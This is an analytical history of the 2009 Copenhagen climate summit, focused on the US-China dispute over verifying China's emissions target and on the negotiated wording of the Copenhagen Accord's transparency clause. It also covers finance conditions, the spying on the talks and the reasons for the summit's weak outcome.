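Checks would not have ensured that Congress acted, although it was plausible that Congress would refuse to act without them. The Congressional Research Service noted in November that the American delegation was negotiating without clear signals about what Congress would support. China would have been making a definite concession without any guarantee that Congress would vote for action in return.

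The remaining reply was that the United States had no climate law of its own. Lee and Johnston argued that the one major power that had never ratified Kyoto had come to Copenhagen with a small pledge and no mandate from its legislature, and was demanding guarantees from others. Kerry conceded in his speech that his country had failed so far. China's government had raised the matter in May. Its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), demanded in *China's Position on the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009) that developed countries outside the Kyoto Protocol, which in practice meant the United States, accept targets of the same legal nature as those inside it, with the same compliance and verification procedures.

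The reply shows that the two countries' promises were unequal in legal standing, and that the American one was no firmer than China's. But China's figures could still have needed checking, and the United States already accepted reviews of its own reports.

### The $100 billion condition

Clinton's conditions for the $100 billion a year were that all the major economies cut their emissions and be open about the cuts. But she made it clear that she mainly meant China, saying that such a commitment was hard to imagine without transparency from the country that was by then probably the world's largest emitter. The money was to come from public and private sources, and she did not say how much the United States would contribute.

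China had its own view of how funding and verification were connected. The Bali text could be read in several ways, and the NDRC took it to mean that only actions foreigners supported with money or technology, in a measurable and verifiable way, were open to measurement, reporting and verification. In November, the negotiator Yu Qingtai applied this reading to the new target. International Business Times' *China says no emissions checks without foreign funds* reports that he expected only a very small proportion of China's measures to qualify for such checks, and that he said nobody could apply the same standards to actions China took "with our own resources".

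On this view, a donor may audit what it pays for. That rule is reasonable for aid but odd for the climate, because the countries rich enough to pay for their own cuts tend to emit the most and would face the fewest checks. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, had meanwhile ruled out public money for China. Dialogue Earth reported that He Yafei, the Chinese vice foreign minister, replied that Stern lacked common sense or was extremely irresponsible. But if China got no money, almost nothing it did would be open to international checking under its own rule.

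The American condition made finance for Bangladesh depend on China's openness about actions that neither Bangladesh nor the United States was paying for. Bangladesh could therefore do everything a donor asked and still receive nothing. Clinton defended the condition by arguing that without action by all the major economies, the consequences for poor countries could be catastrophic, so a deal that left China out would not protect them.

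John Lee called the offer "a clever trap". China led the developing countries' bloc, and many of its members wanted the money. They would blame China for losing it if China refused verification, and if China accepted, the Americans would get what they wanted. Jairam Ramesh, the Indian environment minister, later described being put under the same pressure. By his account, which Lee and Johnston quote, Obama kept telling the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives that they would get no money unless Brazil, South Africa, India and China signed. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, asked Ramesh whether India would deny her country the funds. Ramesh said that none of the four countries wanted to be blamed if the talks broke down, and that China was especially wary of this.

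John Lee overstates how far the American offer trapped China. He writes that other major nations had to put their cuts into a binding agreement and submit to "transparent verification". But Clinton did not use the word "verification" at her press conference, and Stern said there that the immediate aim was a political accord, with a legal one to follow. China could therefore meet the American demand by accepting some form of transparency, and it eventually did. The transcript also doesn't show that the Americans intended a trap, since they would have said much the same if they believed Congress would not fund a deal without checks.

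The offer angered the people it was meant to persuade. In the Chinese press, Feng (2009) joked in *America* that the American representatives did three things in Copenhagen: get off the plane, hold press conferences and pick on China. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi On Premier Wen Jiabao's Participation*, Yang listed the link between China's voluntary target and money for poor countries among the "unreasonable demands" on his country. Lee and Johnston consider the tactic a blunder because it drove India, which Washington usually treated as a counterweight to China, onto China's side. But India already shared China's position on verification, so the offer probably strengthened that alliance rather than creating it.

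### The speeches of 18 December

The leaders' session finally opened with Wen's speech at about 11:30 on Friday morning. In the official English text, *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation To Advance the Historical Process*, Wen (2009) presented the new target alongside China's past record. By his figures, carbon dioxide per unit of output had fallen by 46% between 1990 and 2005, so the target of a 40–45% cut was slightly less than China had already achieved over an equal period. Chinese officials said the target would still be hard to meet. Cao (2009) reports in *Copenhagen* that Li Gao, who headed climate work at the NDRC, told a forum before the summit that China had already closed many of its small, inefficient steel plants and power stations and could not close them again.

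Wen offered to "increase transparency and actively engage in international exchanges, dialogue and cooperation". Science News' *Climate*, which had a reporter in the hall, nevertheless wrote that he had not mentioned the need for transparency in measuring and verifying pledges. The report was correct about verification. Wen offered to publish more and discuss it, but he did not give anyone outside China the right to judge whether it had met its pledges.

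Obama followed at 12:32. In *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference* (Obama, 2009), he asked for national cuts, finance and "a mechanism to review whether we are keeping our commitments". Without accountability, he said, any agreement would be "empty words on a page". He repeated that the $100 billion would come "if—and only if" it formed part of the wider accord. He also said that America would keep cutting its emissions whatever happened in Copenhagen, as Wen had just said of China. If both men meant it, neither country's cuts depended on checking the other's, although the size of the American cut depended on Congress, and Obama could not speak for Congress.

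The two positions were closer than the tone suggested. Obama said that the review "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty". The day before, China had said it was ready for dialogue "that is not intrusive, that does not infringe on China's sovereignty", according to an Associated Press report carried by eNewsUSA (2009). By then, neither side was seeking inspectors in factories, but they still disagreed about whether outsiders could judge China's performance or only discuss it. The two leaders met in a room behind the hall straight after Obama's speech, according to China Daily's *Premier Wen's 60 hours in Copenhagen* (2009).

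### What China meant by sovereignty

China objected on grounds of sovereignty. It argued that it had volunteered its target, would pay for it and owed it to no other state, so whether it had kept the promise was a matter only for Chinese law and the Chinese public. An outside body with authority to judge would hold a power over Chinese domestic policy that China had never granted. According to Hultman, China and India also complained that such monitoring insulted their regulatory systems, which they considered adequate and accountable to their own citizens.

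The NDRC paper demanded that rich countries' targets be measurable, reportable and verifiable under Kyoto's compliance rules, and it accepted checks on actions that received foreign support. So China was not objecting to verification as such. It also did not object to publishing data or answering questions.

The objection is legally weaker than it sounds. A state that agrees to accept inspectors is exercising its sovereignty, and many treaties depend on such consent. Outside checking infringes sovereignty only if others impose it. But tying money to consent made it look less than free, and Hultman suggests that the demand reminded the Chinese and Indian public of an unequal past that both countries wanted to leave behind.

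### Four readings of the refusal

**A principle.** He Yafei insisted on 17 December that China was not afraid of supervision or of being monitored. "It is a matter of principle," he said, in Miller (2009), in *U.S. Cash Promise May Propel Climate Talks Forward*. The public position had also been steady since the spring. If the principle was that foreigners may not examine Chinese domestic policy, however, China had already broken it several times:

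- Like other members of the International Monetary Fund, China consults regularly with the Fund's staff, who question officials and report on its economic policies.
- On joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted a special yearly review of its trade rules for eight years, as well as the reviews that all members undergo and binding rulings in disputes.
- As a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, it lets international inspectors into chemical plants, a far more intrusive check than anything Kerry described.
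- Under Kyoto's carbon-credit scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, accredited outside auditors had to confirm emission cuts at Chinese projects before anyone could sell the credits.

The dispute over carbon credits most closely resembles the one at Copenhagen. According to John Lee, China had received almost half of all the credits issued, worth more than $1 billion. In December 2009 the UN body in charge of the credits suspended approvals for dozens of Chinese wind farms because it suspected that China had lowered its subsidies to make them eligible, which China denied. An international board was judging Chinese energy policy in the same month that Chinese diplomats said this would infringe sovereignty.

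A narrower principle fits these cases better, namely that outsiders may check duties China has accepted by treaty or things that foreigners pay for. The trade and chemical weapons cases involved treaty duties, and foreigners paid for the credits. The 2020 target was not a treaty duty, and foreigners were not paying for it. The IMF fits less well, because its staff comment on policies for which China isn't obliged to achieve a particular result. But China, like every other member, had a treaty duty to hold consultations with the staff, and their criticism carried no penalty.

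China feared that international verification would set a precedent. If outsiders can announce that a country has missed its voluntary target, the target begins to work like an obligation and may turn into a cap. The NDRC paper guarded against this by describing developing countries' actions as "distinct in nature" from rich countries' commitments, both because they were not legally binding and because they were policies and projects rather than national emission limits. Yang complained in consecutive sentences about pressure to accept mandatory cuts and pressure to accept international verification. Li Gao told the forum in Beijing that if China had a red line, it was the Bali roadmap, which kept rich countries' targets under Kyoto separate from developing countries' actions.

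The fear was realistic. The Senate had demanded commitments from developing countries since 1997, and Kerry said in Copenhagen that all major emitters had to take on binding targets. Even William Chandler of the Carnegie Endowment, who was sympathetic to the developing countries' case, thought they should accept a cap on emissions perhaps as early as 2025.

**Weak statistics.** John Lee thought the leadership panicked at the idea that foreigners would discover how badly the country worked. He argued that Beijing could not control 45 million local officials, many of whom falsified their economic results to win promotion. Provinces compiled their figures in about two weeks, three times as fast as many smaller rich economies, and hardly ever missed their targets. According to *When elephants fight*, some Chinese commentators also attributed the refusal to the country's unreliable statistics,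 while others feared that verification would let the United States interfere in China's energy policy.

China's statistics were weak, but that does not prove that the weakness caused the refusal. John Lee cites no official or document for Wen's state of mind, and his account assumes roaming inspection teams, which Kerry and Doniger had ruled out. A review of China's reports would have exposed much less, and some of the worst discrepancies were already visible in the published energy tables. If China expected to meet a target a little below its past performance, it had less reason to fear scrutiny of the result than scrutiny of how it had calculated the numbers. He Yafei's denial does not resolve the question, since an embarrassed government would also have denied it.

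China's position on verification was open to bargaining. Li Gao said before the summit that China was flexible on many matters other than the roadmap. On 17 December Wen told the leaders of Britain, Germany and Japan that China was willing to consult and cooperate on making its actions more transparent. He then sent He Yafei to tell more than 200 journalists where China would hold firm and where it might compromise, according to Beijing Review (2010), a state-run magazine that presents Wen as the hero. The next day China made what Dialogue Earth called a "relatively large concession" on verification, which coincided with a compromise on a global goal of cutting emissions by at least 50%.

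China gave ground under pressure, so its opening position was not absolute. But it may still have cared about that position, since governments also trade away things they value. The view that it never cared explains when China conceded better than why it refused.

The narrow principle and the fear of a precedent fit the evidence best, and they support each other: if verification belongs with obligations, then accepting verification suggests that an obligation exists. Weak statistics probably made Chinese officials more reluctant, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. Each reading implies a different way to reach an agreement:

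| If the main reason was | China could have accepted |
|---|---|
| The narrow principle | Checks on a duty that all parties shared, or on actions that others paid for |
| Fear of a precedent | A review whose rules excluded penalties and any new obligation |
| Weak statistics | A delayed or confidential review, with help to improve the data first |
| Bargaining | Almost any review, for a high enough price |

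Dialogue Earth reported that Chinese negotiators later said they could accept international consultations that were non-invasive and non-punitive and that respected sovereignty. These conditions most closely match the fear of setting a precedent.

### Spying on the talks

A country that lets foreigners examine its data may also worry that they are spies. In January 2014 the Danish newspaper *Information* and the Huffington Post published a document that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The document, *UN Climate Change Conference in Copenhagen* (2009), is dated the summit's opening day. Most of it is the kind of information found in newspapers, but in two top-secret paragraphs at the end an official mentioned a report from late November on China's efforts to coordinate its position with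 India, and another that gave advance details of the Danish hosts' "rescue plan". The official wrote that signals intelligence would "undoubtedly" help to keep American negotiators informed throughout the two weeks.

Others besides the Americans gathered intelligence on the climate talks. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, sent an officer to Copenhagen posing as a British delegate, and another to the next year's talks in Cancún, according to The Intercept (2014). Statewatch's *DENMARK* (2014) describes the job more modestly, as mainly passing intelligence to British negotiators and politicians. In June 2009, while Stern's team was negotiating in Beijing, five people in his office received emails with a malicious attachment that could have given a hacker control of their computers. The attack failed, and a State Department cable quoted by WSWS (2010) did not attribute it to any known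 hostile actor. A Danish source told BBC News' *Emissions impossible* that his colleagues had found "Chinese viruses" on their computers. King's *Documents from whistleblower reveal extensive intelligence operation at 2009 COP15 meeting* reports that several diplomats believed most of the rooms at the 2010 talks in Tianjin, China, were bugged.

It is unclear how much the eavesdropping achieved. One Danish official spoke of a "huge advantage" for the Americans, but The World (2014) concluded that nobody could know whether they had used it. The Hindu's *U.S. spied on 2009 climate summit* reported that Washington had obtained the entire Danish draft early, whereas the NSA document mentions only "advance details". The BBC's source said that news agencies had a copy two weeks before the conference anyway, and he thought no amount of spying could have produced an agreement. According to Grist,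 Ramesh called the operation "completely silly".

The documents contain no sign that anyone used emissions monitoring as a cover for espionage. The NSA wanted to know what governments planned to say and concede, and the document contains nothing about Chinese coal. A team reviewing an emissions inventory sees fuel tables and calculation methods, which would reveal little about a negotiator's instructions. Monitoring and espionage can be kept fairly separate as long as the reviewers' access is narrow. Separating them is harder when inspectors enter factories or government networks, where they may see much more than emissions data.

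Keeping the institutions separate is harder. In July 2009 the State Department asked its diplomats for intelligence on other countries' negotiating positions and, in the same cable, for evidence of "treaty circumvention" in environmental agreements. The request came from the CIA, according to Inside Climate News' *Wikileaks*. The same diplomats were therefore to gather material both for bargaining and for checking whether other countries kept their word. A Chinese official could not be sure that an American reviewer's notes would stay with the reviewers, and the case of the British officer with a delegate's badge shows that people with official roles at the talks could be there for other purposes.

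These disclosures came too late to influence China's position in 2009, but some delegations already suspected spying. Claudia Salerno, Venezuela's chief negotiator, said of the American spying, "We knew." An EU diplomat told King that the bloc rarely printed sensitive papers and often treated private meeting rooms as if someone were listening. Spying could not replace verification. Intercepted calls might reveal what China intended to tell India, but a government could seldom show them to the other parties without exposing its sources, and those parties would have had little reason to believe them.

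## How the verification clause was worded

After their speeches on 18 December, Barack Obama and Wen Jiabao met for 55 minutes. According to Beijing Review (2010), they agreed that the conference should quickly reach a political agreement, told their chief negotiators to keep working and arranged to meet again later that day. The Americans also gave the Chinese draft language on transparency. On the flight home, a White House official said they did this because Wen had been saying the right things, but they wanted more than China "agreeing to agree" (The White House, *Press Gaggle by a Senior Administration Official*, 2009). By mid-evening the two governments had settled on a compromise, which is one sentence in paragraph 5 of the Copenhagen Accord.

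### How Obama reached the room

When the larger group of leaders met again that afternoon, China sent a climate ambassador from its foreign ministry, an official junior to He Yafei, the vice minister who had come in the morning. Obama told his staff that he did not want to "mess around with this anymore" and would talk only to Wen. His aides asked for one meeting with Wen and another with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. They heard that Wen was at his hotel and that Manmohan Singh, the Indian prime minister, was at the airport. Jacob Zuma of South Africa accepted and then withdrew because the others might not come. The Chinese offered 6:15 p.m. for the meeting with Wen and later asked to move it to 7.

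Obama spent the wait with the leaders of Germany, Britain, France, Australia, Ethiopia and others. The official said they discussed a fallback in which everyone else would sign whatever they could agree on if China refused transparency and the other three followed it. He believed that this prospect brought the four back to the negotiations. He gave no evidence that they knew of it, but Jairam Ramesh, the Indian environment minister, recalls that the four leaders began their own meeting by agreeing that nobody should see their group, BASIC, as responsible for a failure.

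### The bargaining over words

*Hard Choices at Copenhagen*, which Ramesh published in The Hindu in June 2014, is the most detailed account of what followed. Obama walked in with Hillary Clinton and several aides and named three unsettled issues: a global goal for cutting emissions by 2050; the measurement, reporting and verification of each country's actions; and a legally binding treaty. He quickly gave way on the global goal. He said that transparency was paramount for the United States and that he would not leave Copenhagen without settling it.

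Ramesh, He Yafei and Michael Froman, who handled international economics at the White House, had already failed to agree on a wording. China had turned down some of Ramesh's suggestions and the United States others. But Ramesh and He Yafei had agreed that India and China would reject any sentence that lacked the phrase "while ensuring that national sovereignty is respected".

Obama sent the aides to a corner of the room to try again. Ramesh suggested "international discussion", and the Americans refused. He suggested "international consultations", and they refused that too, saying the text had to mention "assessment". Ramesh offered "analysis" instead, and his Brazilian counterpart narrowed it to "technical analysis".

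After about ten minutes they went back to the leaders. Ramesh told Obama that the best BASIC could offer was "international consultations and technical analysis", with respect for national sovereignty. BASIC would not accept "scrutiny", "review" or "assessment".

"International consultations" at first sounded to Obama like a talking shop. Ramesh answered that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) already held consultations with their members. Obama said he would accept the word if there was a precedent.

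Obama still wanted "review", "scrutiny" or "assessment" in the second half of the phrase. Ramesh said that those words were politically impossible for BASIC, but that it could accept "technical analysis", since the IMF and the WTO did that anyway. Obama then objected to "technical" because it would limit what the analysis could cover. Ramesh consulted Singh and Wen and proposed dropping the word. Zuma and President Lula of Brazil agreed. Ramesh told Obama that BASIC would accept "international consultations and analysis" if he accepted the reference to national sovereignty. Obama replied, "done". Ramesh credits Obama with overruling his aides.

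Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, was furious at a compromise that Premier Wen Jiabao had accepted. Xie banged the table and shouted, and Wen quietly told the interpreter not to translate. When Obama asked what Xie was saying, Clinton said she thought he was congratulating them, and everyone laughed.

### Where the accounts differ

Ramesh gives himself the leading role in his account, which he wrote more than four years later. Evidence from the time supports some of it. Obama compared the new procedure to the WTO's at a press conference that same night, and Ramesh cited both the IMF and the WTO in the Indian parliament four days later, so he did not invent that argument afterwards. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaigning group, also listed "scrutiny", "verification", "review" and "assessment" as words the Americans had demanded. Ramesh also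 quotes Jeffrey Bader, Obama's adviser on East Asia, who was in the room and wrote in *Obama and China's Rise* that the Indian minister argued "politely but aggressively". Ramesh is the only source for the exact order of offers and refusals.

The account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, which China Daily carried, describes much less conflict. In it, Obama tells the four leaders that the two sides are already very close on the wording, they hold "serious consultations", and journalists outside hear applause. Xinhua left out the disputed words and Xie's outburst. Ramesh, who was on China's side of the argument, says the aides went into the meeting without any agreement, so Xinhua probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

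In extracts from her memoir *Hard Choices*, printed in Millennium Post's *Clinton tells how Obama stopped China's 'secret' meeting with India* (2014), Clinton says that Wen had called a "secret" meeting to stop or dilute the agreement the United States wanted, and that she ducked under the arms of Chinese guards to join it. The White House official insisted that night that Obama had not crashed the meeting but had arrived for his 7 p.m. appointment, having learned on the way that the other three leaders were there. Xinhua reported that Obama was at the door at 6:50, asking Wen whether he was early, which fits the official's version. Clinton was guessing at other people's motives when she described the meeting's purpose, while Ramesh was present from the start. Both could be partly right, since the four may have wanted an agreement, but a weaker one than Obama did.

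The American accounts also give Obama more of the credit. In his memoir, *A Promised Land*, Obama recalls warning the four leaders that if they refused a deal, he would tell the waiting press that they had turned down American emission cuts and money. Ramesh mentions no such threat. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, said in a Georgetown University interview (*Todd Stern*, 2019) that Obama's face-to-face talk with Wen was "absolutely" the breakthrough. Stern remembers looking for wording with the Chinese in the corner and does not mention Ramesh.

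Stern writes that the Americans had two aims in that room, which Ramesh does not mention. They wanted an international review of developing countries' reports, and they wanted each country's pledge "internationalized", meaning that the government would submit it to the UN instead of only announcing it at home. China had agreed to neither beforehand but accepted both by the end.

The second aim may explain why witnesses disagree about what angered Xie. Ramesh says it was the compromise on transparency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Talks offer insight into future U.S.-China diplomacy* (2009), citing Chinese and Western sources two days after the event, reported that Xie exploded when Obama asked whether China would list its targets in an international registry. Wen then handed Obama a draft he could not accept, and the compromise on verification came only after a long debate. Froman, in Georgetown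 University's *Michael Froman* (2019), puts the shouting at the very end, after Obama asked for "just one more thing" and Wen said yes. Obama wanted countries to notify the UN of their commitments and allow some monitoring of them. Members of Wen's delegation then yelled at Wen for 20 or 30 seconds, which the interpreter described as "internal discussion only".

If the listing of targets angered Xie, China's fear of a precedent explains his reaction better than concern about statistics does. A UN list reveals no coal data, but it makes a domestic goal look more like an international commitment.

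Every witness who mentions the outburst says that Wen overrode it. In *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2024), which the University of Chicago quotes, Stern writes that Wen told Obama that Xie's remarks were "not important". Stern thought Wen had improvised, which Chinese leaders seldom did, and had accepted provisions that China "had clearly intended to avoid". Xie's reaction suggests that Xie thought so too.

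### Paragraphs 4 and 5

The leaders put developed countries in paragraph 4 of the Accord and developing countries in paragraph 5. The text, in the UNFCCC's *The Copenhagen Accord* (2009), sets up different checks for different promises:

| Promise | What is open to checking | Who checks | Under what rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries' targets for 2020 | The emission cuts delivered | Not stated, but existing rules already provided for international expert teams | Existing guidelines and any that the conference adds |
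| Developed countries' finance | The money delivered | Not stated | The same |
| Developing countries' supported actions | The actions themselves | International verifiers, not further described | Guidelines adopted by the conference |
| Developing countries' unsupported actions | The actions at home; abroad, the country's report on them | The country itself verifies; unnamed outsiders consult and analyse | "Clearly defined guidelines", not yet written |

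China's 2020 target falls almost entirely in the last row, because China expected little foreign money for it. For actions in that row, the leaders used the word "verification" only for what each government does at home, and they set no standard for that domestic check. Internationally, developing countries have to "communicate information on the implementation of their actions", which is then subject to the consultations and analysis. An outsider could therefore question China's report but had no right to inspect a mine or a power station.

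The verbs also differ. Developed countries "commit to implement" their targets, while developing countries "will implement" actions. The poorest countries and small island states "may" act, voluntarily and with support.

The Americans made their most concrete gain elsewhere in paragraph 5, where developing countries agreed to report every two years and to include their national emission inventories. China had filed only one report so far, and regular reports would give outsiders a series of figures to compare. Ramesh describes no argument over this requirement, although it probably did more to open China's emissions record to outsiders than the choice between "analysis" and "assessment".

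Paragraph 8 kept a milder form of Clinton's condition for the $100 billion a year. Developed countries promised to work towards that sum "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". The leaders left out Obama's "if—and only if" and did not specify what would happen to the money if a country was not transparent enough.

### What each word would have allowed

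The leaders defined none of the words they fought over. In ordinary diplomatic use, they run roughly from the weakest check to the strongest:

| Word | What outsiders could do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Receive the country's report | India had promised its parliament to go no further |
| Discussion | Talk about the report | The Americans refused it |
| Consultations | Question the government and hear its answers | The Americans refused it, then Obama accepted it |
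| Technical analysis | Examine data, methods and arithmetic | BASIC offered it and Obama refused it |
| Analysis | Examine anything in the report, including whether policies work | Both sides accepted it |
| Assessment, review or scrutiny | Reach a judgement on the country's performance | BASIC refused all three |
| Verification | Declare whether the reported result is true | Left to the country itself, except for supported actions |

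The main distinction is between "analysis" and "assessment". An analyst can show that China's coal figures do not add up and leave readers to draw their own conclusion, while an assessor is expected to state the conclusion. In practice the difference is small, because an analysis that finds a 10% gap in the emissions total gives readers most of what they wanted to know. But a government can dismiss a reader's inference as opinion more easily than it could dismiss an official finding that it had missed its target.

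Dropping "technical" could have mattered a good deal for China, because its target depended on its GDP figures as well as its emissions. Under "technical analysis", China could have argued that the analysts should keep to emission factors and fuel tables. With plain "analysis", the other side could argue for asking about GDP too, though it might not get an answer.

The precedents were stronger than the wording they were used to support. After an IMF consultation, the Fund's staff write their own appraisal of the country's policies. The WTO's regular trade policy reviews are public and let other members ask questions, but members may not use them to enforce obligations. If the climate guidelines had followed the IMF model, Obama would have got most of an "assessment" under another name. But the Accord mentions neither organisation, so the comparison was not binding.

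BASIC got its sovereignty clause, slightly reworded. Ramesh and He Yafei had wanted the consultations to take place "while ensuring" respect for sovereignty. In the final version, the future guidelines "will ensure" it. This made the clause an instruction to the people who would write the rules, and China could quote it against any rule it disliked. But the leaders did not say what would count as a breach of sovereignty, so other governments could reply that a proposed rule did not breach it.

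The leaders left nearly all the practical questions to those guidelines: who would do the analysis, whether the analysts could see the data behind a report, whether a government had to answer their questions, whether the results would be public, and what would happen if the analysts and the government disagreed. They specified that the conference would adopt the guidelines for supported actions, but for consultations and analysis they named neither a body nor a deadline. If the conference took on the job, it would decide by consensus, so China could block a strict text and the United States an empty one. A deadlock would have suited China better, because without guidelines there would be no consultations. The United States had leverage against this through the finance, which it had tied to transparency.

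### How each side described the clause

Obama spoke to the press at 10:30 that night, before the full conference had seen the Accord. According to the White House's *President Obama at Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009), he said that each country would list its commitments in an appendix and that these would be subject to consultation and analysis, much as the WTO examines its members' progress. None of it would be legally binding, but "we'll know who is meeting and who's not meeting the mutual obligations". For example, he said, if he claimed to be cutting emissions by changing mileage standards for cars, people could check whether the new standards were in effect.

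That is easy to verify, because anyone can look up a regulation. But confirming that a policy existed would not have shown whether China had met its intensity target.

When a reporter asked whether verification would remain a source of friction with China, Obama answered that the problem "actually is not going to be verification". He said that consultations and analysis would "tell us a lot of what we need to know" and that satellite imagery could monitor much of the rest. That morning he had said that a deal without a transparency provision would be "a hollow victory", as the Los Angeles Times' *In Copenhagen, Obama urges action* reported. He now had such a provision and good reason to present it as sufficient. But the Americans would hardly have needed to spend the day fighting for the clause if satellites could have done the job. Obama's confidence in satellites was premature, since none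 then in orbit could have checked whether China was meeting its target.

Obama thought the harder question was how to stop every country from missing its goals ten years later without consequences. He said governments should work towards something more binding, but that "Kyoto was legally binding and everybody still fell short anyway". This exaggerated Kyoto's failure, since its targets covered 2008 to 2012 and no country could yet have missed one, though some were well off course. Wen had used Kyoto's record to make much the same point.

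In Delhi, Ramesh had to persuade an audience with the opposite worry. Before the summit he had assured parliament that India would supply only information about actions it paid for itself. On 22 December Ramesh (2009), in *'There Has Been A Shift'*, admitted moving from "information" to "consultations" and "analysis". He defended the change with the same precedents he had used with Obama. In Copenhagen he had cited the IMF to show that consultations would be more than talk, but now he cited it to show that they would do no harm. India consulted the IMF every year, he said in IANS's *'Copenhagen Accord will not harm India's national interest'*, and "no sovereignty is affected".

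Arun Jaitley, who led the opposition in the upper house, was not reassured. According to The Hindu, he argued that the clause was ambiguous enough for rich countries to claim in the next round of talks that India had agreed to international verification. Obama's phrase about "mutual obligations" suggests that this concern was reasonable. Ramesh replied, according to Business Standard, that governments would devise the guidelines later and that the Accord already required those guidelines to protect sovereignty.

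## Whether the verification dispute caused the weak outcome

The evidence is against the common explanation that Copenhagen failed because China refused to let outsiders verify its emission cuts. That explanation holds only if a binding treaty was within reach, the verification dispute blocked it, and the dispute was still unresolved when the conference failed to adopt the Accord, and the evidence is against all three. The explanation was easy to believe at the time because the Los Angeles Times reported on the last day that the biggest movement still had to come from the United States and China, who were "fencing over the transparency issue". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin afterwards counted measurement, reporting and verification among the major stumbling blocks on the way to the summit.

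People who call the outcome weak also mean different things. The Accord was not legally binding, it gave no figure for how much the world or the rich countries would cut their emissions, and the full conference did not adopt it. Different people were responsible for each of these failures, and the leaders had accepted three weeks before the conference that it would not produce a treaty.

### No binding treaty

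On 15 November 2009 Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, flew to Singapore and told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders what he thought Copenhagen could still produce. *Address by Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen at the Climate Session* (Rasmussen, 2009) describes a political text of five to eight pages, with annexes listing what each country would do and a system for measuring, reporting and verifying those actions. Negotiators would work out the treaty afterwards, to a deadline fixed in Copenhagen.

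Nineteen of the forum's 21 members were there, including Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao. Michael Froman of the White House said afterwards that the leaders thought it unrealistic to expect a full binding agreement in the 22 days left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Idea takes hold for 2-step climate pact* (2009). Obama spoke in favour of the Danish plan. Froman was less specific about Hu's position, but thought he supported using Copenhagen as a step towards a fuller agreement. China had not yet announced its 2020 target, so there was no Chinese figure to verify.

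American law was one obstacle to a stronger outcome. By November the Obama administration had conceded that Congress would not pass a climate bill before the summit. Payne (2009), in *State of Play*, wrote on the conference's second day that the Senate votes to ratify a climate treaty were not assured, and that Obama might wait for a domestic law before promising anything that needed ratification. Presidents often avoid this problem by making executive agreements, which do not need approval by two-thirds of the Senate. But the Senate's foreign relations committee had stated, when it considered the 1992 climate treaty, that any later decision to adopt targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. Payne also listed verification among the areas where Copenhagen might make real progress.

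Critics of the United States put more weight on this than on anything China did. Hunter (2010), in *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance*, described the American position as tied to the prospects of a bill in Congress and noted that the administration had been deliberately vague about legal form since May. In the first week at Copenhagen, the two largest emitters, China and the United States, both opposed Tuvalu's call for talks on a single binding agreement. China preferred to keep Kyoto. According to Hunter, the United States opposed both options because either would have drawn it into an agreement modelled on Kyoto.

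An American climate law might not have been enough either. Daniel Bodansky, an American law professor, argued in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime* that the United States and China disagreed about the basic design of a treaty. The United States would accept legal commitments only if developing countries did too, though theirs could be much milder. China ruled out that condition by refusing any legal commitment to limit its emissions. The countries with Kyoto targets would not take on a second round unless the United States and the big emerging economies were bound to do their share, which China's position also ruled out.

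Bodansky therefore considered the Accord a rather skilful compromise. Both groups of countries would list what they intended to do, which gave the Americans the symmetry they wanted, and none of it was legally binding, which suited China. No one had to decide whether Kyoto would continue. His diagnosis fits the record well, because the two governments had held these positions for years and neither changed them at Copenhagen. On his account, the verification dispute did little to cause the weak outcome, because China could have let foreign experts review its figures and still refused to sign a treaty.

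Strict checks on a voluntary Chinese goal would not have met the Senate's 1997 demand for actual commitments. A defender of the common explanation could still argue that senators who feared losing jobs to China might have voted for a climate bill if they could see that China was keeping its promises. The clause that Obama brought home did not rescue the bill, and in October 2010 Bodansky still thought an American climate law a long shot at best. This does not settle the question, because the clause was weaker than the one the Americans had wanted and the Senate had other reasons to hesitate.

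The leaders did lose something on legal form in Copenhagen itself, if the outcome is judged against Rasmussen's plan rather than against a treaty. Some drafts on the final day set a deadline for a binding treaty, either within six months or by December 2010 at the latest, but the Accord has no deadline for one.

### No figures for cutting emissions

The best evidence about the missing numbers is a recording of the leaders' talks on the afternoon of Friday 18 December, extracts of which the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published in May 2010. Someone had made the recording by accident, and it covers about an hour and a half of a ten-hour meeting of some 25 countries. In their report on it, Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter quote the leaders arguing at length about percentages but quote nobody arguing about verification.

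The draft in front of the leaders set a goal of halving global emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. It also had two blanks, marked X and Y, for the cuts by industrialised and emerging countries. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, wanted them filled in, and said the leaders could not go out and say nice things while X and Y waited for a year. An Indian delegate objected that she was prejudging the options. "Then you don't want legally binding!" she answered. Jens Stoltenberg, the Norwegian prime minister, pointed out that India itself had proposed including figures for the rich countries.

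He Yafei, the vice foreign minister, was still speaking for China at that stage. He asked for more time, then said of the 50% goal, "We cannot accept it." Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, accused China of hypocrisy, complaining that the West had promised to cut its emissions by 80% while China said commitments were for others.

Rapp and colleagues write that the global goal would have required the United States, China and India each to halve their emissions. That is not quite right, because countries can divide a world total unevenly. But simple subtraction shows why China disliked it:

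emissions left for developing countries = world limit − emissions of rich countries

If the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel in 1990 are set at 100, rich countries produced roughly 67 and developing countries 33. Halving the total leaves 50. If rich countries cut their own emissions by 80%, they would use about 13 of that, leaving 37 for developing countries. Developing countries were already emitting around 70 in 2009, so they would have had to cut by nearly half over the next forty years, with larger populations and much larger economies. Even if rich countries emitted nothing, developing countries would have had to cut by almost 30%. Merkel made this last point in the room as an argument for including developing countries. For China it was a reason to refuse, because a global goal combined with a target for rich countries in effect caps everyone else's emissions.

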